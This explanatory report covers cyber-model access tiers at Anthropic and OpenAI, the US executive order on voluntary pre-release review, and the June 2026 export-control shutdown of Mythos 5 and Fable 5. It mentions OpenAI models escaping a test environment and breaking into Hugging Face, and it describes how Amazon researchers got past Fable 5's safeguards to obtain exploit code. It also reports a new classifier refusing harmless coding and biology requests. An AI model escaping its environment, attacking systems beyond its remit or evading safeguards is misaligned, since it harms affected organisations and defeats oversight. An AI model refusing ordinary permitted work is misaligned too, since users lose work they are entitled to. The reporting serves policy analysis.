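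Even with the filters removed, the model still refuses requests that OpenAI trained it to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test with requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%, up from 57.3% for the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber. The test measured only whether the models complied, so it doesn't show how many blocked requests would have come from honest defenders.

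Most defenders don't need the specialised model, and OpenAI recommends starting with Daybreak Blue. In another OpenAI test, models had to find flaws and write good reports about them. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short.

Approval for GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly spared a user some refusals, but approval for GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, provides an ability that the public model does not have, so a mistake in vetting could do more harm. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even where Astra does not refuse, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026). GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same research set-up, according to Bot Mutiny's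 *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Approved defenders | Those whose authorised work includes advanced research, exploit development or red teaming | Selected Daybreak Red customers, with the rest to follow |
| Models | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber |
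| Reduced safeguards | No filters around the model, but its own refusals remain | Few refusals, even of advanced requests | Permissive within the authorised scope, with extra monitoring |
| Approval | Basic application | Separate approval | Further approval for this model |

OpenAI also had to consider what the model might do even if its user was honest. OpenAI's own models had carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment, and customers worried that a model testing their networks could do something similar. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the incident to teach it to leave alone any system its user had placed off limits.

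### Cloud providers and security companies

Google and Microsoft were founding partners in Glasswing and, like Amazon, sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, but they don't decide which customers may use Mythos. A customer links its cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal and applies there, and access to Mythos starts about five business days after approval. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires a way for people to review automated safety warnings, which Amazon's Bedrock service lacks. For now, only organisations that Anthropic has exempted from its data retention rules can use the programme on Bedrock.

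Security companies provide another indirect route to these models. OpenAI lets approved partners, including the consultancy Accenture, bring its cyber models into their products and services. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service. A security firm's staff may use Claude on a customer's behalf if the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A firm can also sell a defensive product in which customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

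Moonshot AI has no comparable choice to make about the Kimi models whose weights it publishes.

### How vetting works

**Identity and employer.** An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a passport or other official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and an owner or administrator of its account must submit the application. Approval covers only that account, so a company with several accounts must apply for each. OpenAI has separate routes for individuals, businesses and governments. An employee can start a company's application, but an administrator must approve and submit it.

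Both companies ask what work the applicant plans to do. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant already does such work. A testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent entry in the CVE list that credits it. A smaller firm without such proof must be at least a year old and have two certified testers and a recent client reference or test report. Anthropic prefers evidence in public registries and usually rejects LinkedIn profiles and screenshots.

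Permission to attack a particular system is harder to check. OpenAI limits users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Both companies rely heavily on the applicant's word, at least until monitoring picks up something suspicious.

**Account security.** A thief who takes over an approved account gets the model without any vetting. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires a second proof of identity at login and weekly replacement of API keys, the codes that let software use the model. From 15 December it will also require a login method that resists phishing (tricking people into revealing their credentials) and will stop accepting long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic accepts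 an organisation's own statement that it has these controls in place.

OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, users at organisations must log in to Daybreak Red through a central company system, and GPT-6 Cyber by default accepts their API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

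**Logging and data retention.** LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) says security specialists in the Cyber Verification Program accept closer surveillance in exchange for models without the usual filters. Anthropic keeps members' data to look for misuse, unless an organisation has an exemption. It is also preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. OpenAI does not grant "zero data retention" by default either, and GPT-6 Cyber contacts OpenAI more often than earlier models when a user requests high-risk work.

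These records may contain research that a defender hopes to sell, as well as details of the defender's network. In late October OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, later told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse.

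Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving customers without approval is one ground for removal. If an organisation exceeds the limit on users, all its workspaces on Anthropic's developer platform automatically lose their special access until the number of users falls back within the limit. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

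### Three applicants

Among large banks, JPMorganChase was in Glasswing from the start, and US Bank takes part in OpenAI's programme. Another large bank would have to apply. Its security team could expect an answer from Anthropic on Defense Access within about two days. To get access for its red team, the bank would also have to describe the team, prove that it runs a serious security programme, and provide evidence of the testers' skill, such as professional certificates. The cybersecurity section of its annual report would be enough proof of the security programme. If the bank hires outside testers, their firm has to apply instead.

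Few banks would need Anthropic's Specialized Access. The company's examples of its use include testing the systems that transfer money between banks. A bank with authority to run such tests could apply, but the review has no deadline. A bank's administrator would apply to OpenAI for Daybreak Blue, then Daybreak Red, and finally GPT-6 Cyber. A bank with security and compliance departments should handle these applications easily, though it may object to the data retention.

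In April, a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library could ask for Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Claude for Open Source programme. Since October, the same person has been able to apply for Defense Access with a photo ID. Defense Access includes Mythos, but subscribers to the cheapest paid plan have to buy extra credits to use it. The maintainer could use it to check whether a reported flaw is real and work on a patch, but not to develop exploits. Daybreak Blue offers a similar service to individuals who have a hardware security key.

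A volunteer with only a few free hours a week may prefer to let someone else run the model. In October Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which regularly scans, for free, open-source projects that sign up. OpenAI had already provided free scans to more than 1,000 projects by April. TestingCatalog describes another OpenAI scheme from June, Patch the Planet, in which security firms such as Trail of Bits work with maintainers to get flaws fixed. Anthropic also has a $35 million fund for organisations that help open-source projects, but it gives them Claude credits, which cover computing but not a volunteer's time.

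Verification can be fast. AppSec Santa (2026) describes an independent security researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and whose application Anthropic approved that afternoon, before the three tiers existed. Today the researcher could get Defense Access and use it for bug bounties. However, bounty hunters often need a working exploit to prove a flaw is serious, and Anthropic reserves exploit development for organisations. A researcher who owns a registered company might still qualify for Red Team Access, especially if the company has a recent CVE credit in its name.

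OpenAI's scheme is more favourable to a lone researcher. In August the company opened both Daybreak tiers to approved individuals, so such a researcher could in principle use GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber is much harder to get, because OpenAI chose its first users from existing Daybreak Red customers and designed several of the conditions for companies.

### A short list or verified identity?

Anthropic kept its list of users short because it lacked strong enough safeguards. Its other main reason was that a few organisations maintain a very large share of the software that everyone else uses, so helping them first could protect many people before similar models spread.

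OpenAI argued in April that risk depends on the user as well as the model. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposes clear criteria, such as identity checks, that OpenAI can apply to large and small defenders and gradually automate. In February, OpenAI had predicted that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, which weakens the case for limiting access to a short list of users.

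Critics of the short list object to the power it gives AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also need access to the best models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got Mythos Preview in April, while many of their smaller competitors did not. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like it.

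A weakness of wide access is that an identity check can establish who someone is, but not what they will do with the model or whether they will keep their account secure. Objective criteria are also harder for some applicants to meet, since certificates, audits and company-controlled devices are routine for a bank but expensive for a two-person testing firm.

Even a generous identity scheme may not protect the people who maintain shared code. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomes a head start for vetted defenders but argues that it mainly protects companies with large compliance budgets, while independent maintainers have to deal with whatever automated tools find in their code. This criticism is fair for GPT-6 Cyber, which volunteers are unlikely to get soon, but less fair for the two programmes as a whole, since maintainers can apply to the lower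 tiers and receive free scans. This help doesn't give them more time to write patches, however.

In practice, OpenAI has had to choose who gets access. After it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, TechCrunch ran the headline "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too". OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber further, starting with a select group of customers, although it plans to include the rest of Daybreak Red. Anthropic has widened access, from about 50 organisations to a programme that any individual with a paid account can apply to join. The companies now differ most over whether an individual should ever have a model that builds exploits without restriction.

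The US government also has a growing say in who gets the most permissive access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with US officials, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request.

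## What early access does the United States government ask for?

In August 2024, the Commerce Department institute now called CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models for testing before and after release. The government had little say in who could use the models until Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers of the most cyber-capable models can give the government access first, for up to 30 days, and then choose the next users together with officials. Participation is voluntary, and the government has kept the detailed terms secret.

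### The earlier testing agreements

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to two limits of the 2024 agreements. They did not provide for public reporting of the tests, and they left out other leading developers. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

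NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities. CAISI is also the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. It also examines some models not covered by these agreements, such as China's Kimi K3.

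As announced, the agreements cover testing and research. They don't give power companies or browser makers access to a model before its release; the executive order added that access.

### How the order came about

Trump revoked the previous administration's main order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By early May 2026, his officials were discussing government review of models before release. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*, citing the *New York Times*, describes a plan for a working group of technology executives and officials to design the procedures. ONCD was also drafting a framework that would require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state or local governments deployed them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The AI companies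 cooperated with the White House, partly because they hoped to avoid harsher measures.

On 19 May, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and others on a planned order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he did not like "certain aspects of it" and did not want to hinder America's lead over China.

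The rejected version of the executive order proposed a 90-day review period, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration had also considered making reviews mandatory but dropped the idea. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the rejected version, called the cut to 30 days in the version Trump signed "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

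### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three departments 60 days to create a testing process and a framework for access. The three were the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the Commerce Department, among others.

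A classified testing process measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" against a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that could provide detailed information about dangerous biological viruses but was poor at hacking would therefore not qualify. The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and other defence officials. The Commerce Department isn't on that list, even though it houses CAISI. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

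The framework is voluntary and lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against theft, including by insiders;
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that will get the model early, in order to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

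The 30 days in the order run up to the date the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The government therefore gets access first, then the partners, then the public. Press accounts often describe the 30 days as the time before public release, and Breaking Defense, for instance, describes the government and its partners as sharing them. The order sets no minimum length for the government's period of early access and no length for the partners'.

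Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any requirement for a licence, preclearance or permit to develop, publish, release or distribute an AI model. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so it gives developers no way to appeal the NSA's classification.

### One imaginary model

Suppose that an American company has nearly finished a closed model called Kestrel, which has built working exploits in the company's own tests. In early March the company asks the government whether Kestrel is covered, and the NSA runs its classified tests. If Kestrel falls below the threshold, the government asks nothing more of the company under section 3. If Kestrel reaches the threshold, the company learns that the model is covered, but may not learn which tests decided this or how close the result was.

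The company then hands over a nearly final version on 10 March. Government staff can use it until 9 April at the latest, for example to see which attacks it makes easier or to look for flaws in federal systems. During those weeks the company and the officials agree on a list of partners, perhaps a grid operator, two security firms and the maker of a popular browser. The partners start work on 9 April. If the company gives them four weeks, it releases Kestrel to the public on 7 May.

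Those four weeks are the company's choice, and they matter more to most defenders than the 30 days do. The government's period can help it protect its own networks and warn others, but a browser maker can't use Kestrel to search its own code until the partners' period begins. The more serious bugs that Mythos Preview found took an average of two weeks to patch, so a partner period of a few days would leave most such bugs open. Sacks's point about avoiding delay holds if the government's review overlaps with the company's ordinary launch preparations, but also giving partners a useful head start is likely to delay the public release.

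The officials might also conclude that Kestrel is too dangerous to release, but Section 3 gives them no power to stop the company from releasing it. They could ask the company to strengthen its safeguards, or they could use another law, as the Commerce Department did when it applied export controls to two Anthropic models ten days after the order.

The company could also have skipped the process. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a developer can decline to hand over a model but "can't decline the label". That is true under the order's text, although the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model without the developer's help. If the company had stayed silent, Kestrel might have received the label only after it was on sale, too late for the partners to have a head start.

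### What companies learned in August

The finished framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the text to a larger group, which included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document, so companies are working largely from memory.

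Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August that a covered frontier model is defined as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. One person later told Axios that companies were in effect supposed to know a new frontier model when they were making one. The definition also differs from the order's, which has a cyber threshold and no exception for open models. If the NSA's threshold still decides which models are covered, the vagueness is a bigger problem for a company planning a launch than for the government.

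Under the handling rules, the government would hold submitted models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final release. A near-final version shows more accurately what customers will get, but it leaves less time to change the model if the review finds a problem. Several agencies share the review, and in September companies still did not know how they were supposed to approach the government.

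Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but did not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's staff. That would be significant, because companies use their unreleased models internally, and an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. However, the order mentions insider risk as one of the dangers to guard against when the government has a model, so the rule may apply to government staff instead.

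The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), is unsurprised because he thinks a scheme built on cooperation was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Washington has considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and an official warning against using them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears a few closed AI companies dominating the market more than it fears Chinese competition.

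Hoefer's argument explains the omission of Chinese models but not of American ones. An American company that plans to publish a model's weights can cooperate as easily as OpenAI can, and a head start for defenders is more useful when nobody can recall the model afterwards. Officials may have recognized this. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies on 4 August they were considering adding open-weight models later.

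The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by an unreleased model, such as the harm OpenAI's models caused at Hugging Face. Congress has passed no law on such reports, and existing state laws would not have covered that case. When Axios asked about this and other gaps, the White House said it "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on carrying out the framework.

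### Why the text is still secret

The order requires the government to classify the benchmarking process, but doesn't require it to classify or publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that when reporters asked for the text on 3 August, a White House official replied that something could be unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the companies heard that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Mitchell reports two justifications for the secrecy: national security, and that the document is still evolving.

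Critics of the decision differ widely in their politics. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some passages, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and structure so that Congress could use them in writing its own rules.

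Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, similarly told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the programme works. This distinction is persuasive. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to avoid the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which skills worry the NSA most. It is harder to see what an adversary would gain from knowing how to apply or how long a review takes. The document is still changing, but that does not explain much of the secrecy, since agencies routinely publish drafts and revise them.

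The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks only the framework, its terms, its participants and the criteria for access, not the classified benchmarks. It also argues that the government has never identified the law that authorises the review.

The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, but these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* mentions an agreement between the two sides. On 30 October, ONCD replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. One is a draft of the order from 24 May, three days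 after the cancelled signing, with a discussion between ONCD and the government's lawyers about legal authority.

ONCD withheld the framework itself under three exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged material such as advice given before a decision. The use of Exemption 1 seems inconsistent with the official's reply in August, which treated the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified some or all of the text since then, or the text may contain details of the classified threshold. The use of Exemption 5 is also open to question. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told Mitchell that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records".

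The framework was therefore still secret in November, three months after it was finished. Outsiders can't tell whether officials have changed it since, for example by adding open-weight models.

### Who counts as a trusted partner?

The order's only guidance on choosing partners is that early access should promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. It doesn't set a size limit, a security standard or an application procedure. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, publish conditions for most of their tiers.

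Officials used the term before the framework existed. When the government began to ease its June restrictions on Mythos 5, agencies chose the first organisations to get the model back. Protect Democracy notes that the organisations' names and the reasons for choosing them are not public. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of partners would now need government approval. A White House official denied that the government gives "approvals for AI releases" and called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

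The denial doesn't fully address the report, because approving a list of users is different from approving a release. Later evidence supports CNBC's report at least for Anthropic's highest and most permissive tier, where the company reviews every application with US officials. The extent of officials' involvement in the lower tiers is less clear.

Companies have good reason to want the status. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described it as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America. A security firm with a few weeks' head start could find flaws in its products before its rivals did, and advertise that. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" but worried about vague criteria for both models and partners. Without published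 criteria, a rejected company can't tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked connections in the administration.

Section 2 of the order separately tells CISA to help smaller defenders, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it is unclear how the government would pay for expanded tools and services for states and local authorities. Volunteers who maintain open-source software seem to have no way to become trusted partners, according to Protect Democracy, although they can apply to the companies' own programmes.

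### Can a developer refuse?

Some critics think the arrangement is too weak because developers can ignore it. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The day Trump signed the order, the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation and several others called on Congress to make such reviews mandatory.

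Others think developers have too little freedom to refuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, describes it as soft compliance and argues that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Ji and describes a letter in which five Democratic senators asked for clear public rules in place of shifting instructions from the White House.

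The administration rejects the idea that it licenses AI. In June the White House stated that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", saying such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Section 3 of the order supports this, since it contains no penalty for staying out. But the text is a poor guide to what would happen to a company that refused. The export-control directive came ten days after the signing, and later that month OpenAI limited its newest models to trusted partners at the government's request. Forlini reports that the government also worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's wider release on 9 July, and that Google gave it early access to a cyber model later that month. These companies cooperated before the framework was finished, so the framework alone can't explain why they did.

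The largest American developers therefore seem unlikely to refuse, since they have the most to lose from a dispute with the government. Refusal is more likely among companies that officials didn't invite. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern that these companies may stay out because they know too little about the terms. Many of them have less advanced models that the framework probably wouldn't cover, but this could change quickly for a company that is catching up.

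A smaller developer that is left out can release a model without waiting for a review. But Nolan found that some open-source companies feared losing business, because customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. Those that wanted a review didn't know whether they could submit a model.

Companies that take part also face risks. The Congressional Research Service expects them to face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and test results. It also warns that federal systems could become a target for attackers if they hold sensitive details about models and cyber threats.

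## What happened when Washington restricted access by order?

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that made early government access voluntary, the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 two weeks later, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of customers that officials had cleared.

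| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | A few Glasswing members | Not yet released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 US companies and agencies | About 20 approved customers |
| 1 July | Public | US organisations first, with talks about other Glasswing members continuing | Approved customers |

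### From release to shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers used prompts that got past the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials, and PBS reported that Trump agreed with his concerns. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, officials called Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic asked what the problem was, since the Commerce Department's tests of Fable 5 had revealed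 no significant concerns. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls. People familiar with the decision said that NSA officials were not involved, although the executive order had just given the NSA's director the job of judging which models are dangerous enough to be covered.

Lutnick's letter required a licence to send either model to any other country or to share it with a foreign national anywhere, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence but, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by News Times (2026), didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

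### Why a rule about nationality shut everyone out

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but it took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows only roughly where a user is, so a filter based on location would have let in a French engineer in Texas and blocked an American in Paris. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that Anthropic had chosen, for privacy reasons, not to collect users' nationality, and argues that the shutdown would have been much smaller if it had.

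Nationality records would have solved only part of the problem. Many people use Claude through another company's software, which sends their requests to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such a company could break the rule if a foreign employee or contractor used the model indirectly. Anthropic knew every Mythos 5 customer, but it didn't know which of their staff were foreign. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including some who might have helped to fix the safeguards.

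Press reports disagreed about whether the ban covered green-card holders (lawful permanent residents). The *New York Times* interpreted it as covering them, but the definition in the export rules exempts them.

### How serious was the bypass?

The government never published its evidence, so its account came mainly from David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI czar. Sacks wrote on 13 June that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this and said Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. Sacks also described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export controls as a reluctant last resort, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

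Anthropic had already given its account on the evening of 12 June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the bypass narrow and said that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks many forbidden abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow bypass, and argued that recalling models over them "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

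Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them. Every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic had a large stake in these findings, but they have some outside support. Officials told the *New York Times* that Amazon's document was misleading and that GPT-5.5 had the same worrying abilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the research, wrote that it was "not a jailbreak".

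This bypass therefore probably gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Officials had more reason to worry about a wider bypass of Fable 5 that they had not yet seen, because it could have exposed the skills of Mythos 5. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for acting quickly: a cautious government stops the export first and judges the technical merits later. That is a reasonable argument for a pause of a few days while experts check the finding, but a weaker defence of an order that applied "until further notice" and didn't tell the company what it had to fix.

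Some observers suspected another motive, hostility toward Anthropic. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March, after it sought limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". The public evidence doesn't show whether officials acted from fear, hostility or both.

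### How access came back

Senior Anthropic executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, negotiated with Lutnick and other officials for two weeks. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei kept a low profile in the talks, which helped reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. The exemption covered organisations listed in an annex "and their foreign national employees", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The original rule had been unworkable for American companies with foreign staff, and including those employees removed that problem.

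The government had released the model with fewer safeguards while blocking the safer public version. This makes some sense if officials cared most about who the users were, since Anthropic could name every organisation that had Mythos 5 but had hundreds of millions of other customers. But the German broadcaster DW reported that the administration did not reveal how it chose the organisations.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers had confidence even in the version that the order took off the market.

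The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes user complaints that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- to give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them;
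- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and let them test the fixes;
- to share its threat reports before publication and take part in the government's vulnerability clearinghouse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research and testing;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed four measures: how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it, and how easily others can discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. The scale could help officials and companies discuss a finding in the same terms, but it doesn't bind the government to any particular response.

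### What defenders lost

The cleared American organisations lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks because of the shutdown, after having it for three days at most. Other members of Glasswing waited longer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban hit cyber defenders at international partners and that every organisation on the 26 June list was American. Earlier that month, Anthropic had admitted members from over 15 countries to Glasswing.

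Security professionals objected almost at once. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration on 14 June to lift the ban. They wrote that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models, and that the shutdown shortened it. She also warned that a blunt ban could slow patching and push teams into less transparent workarounds.

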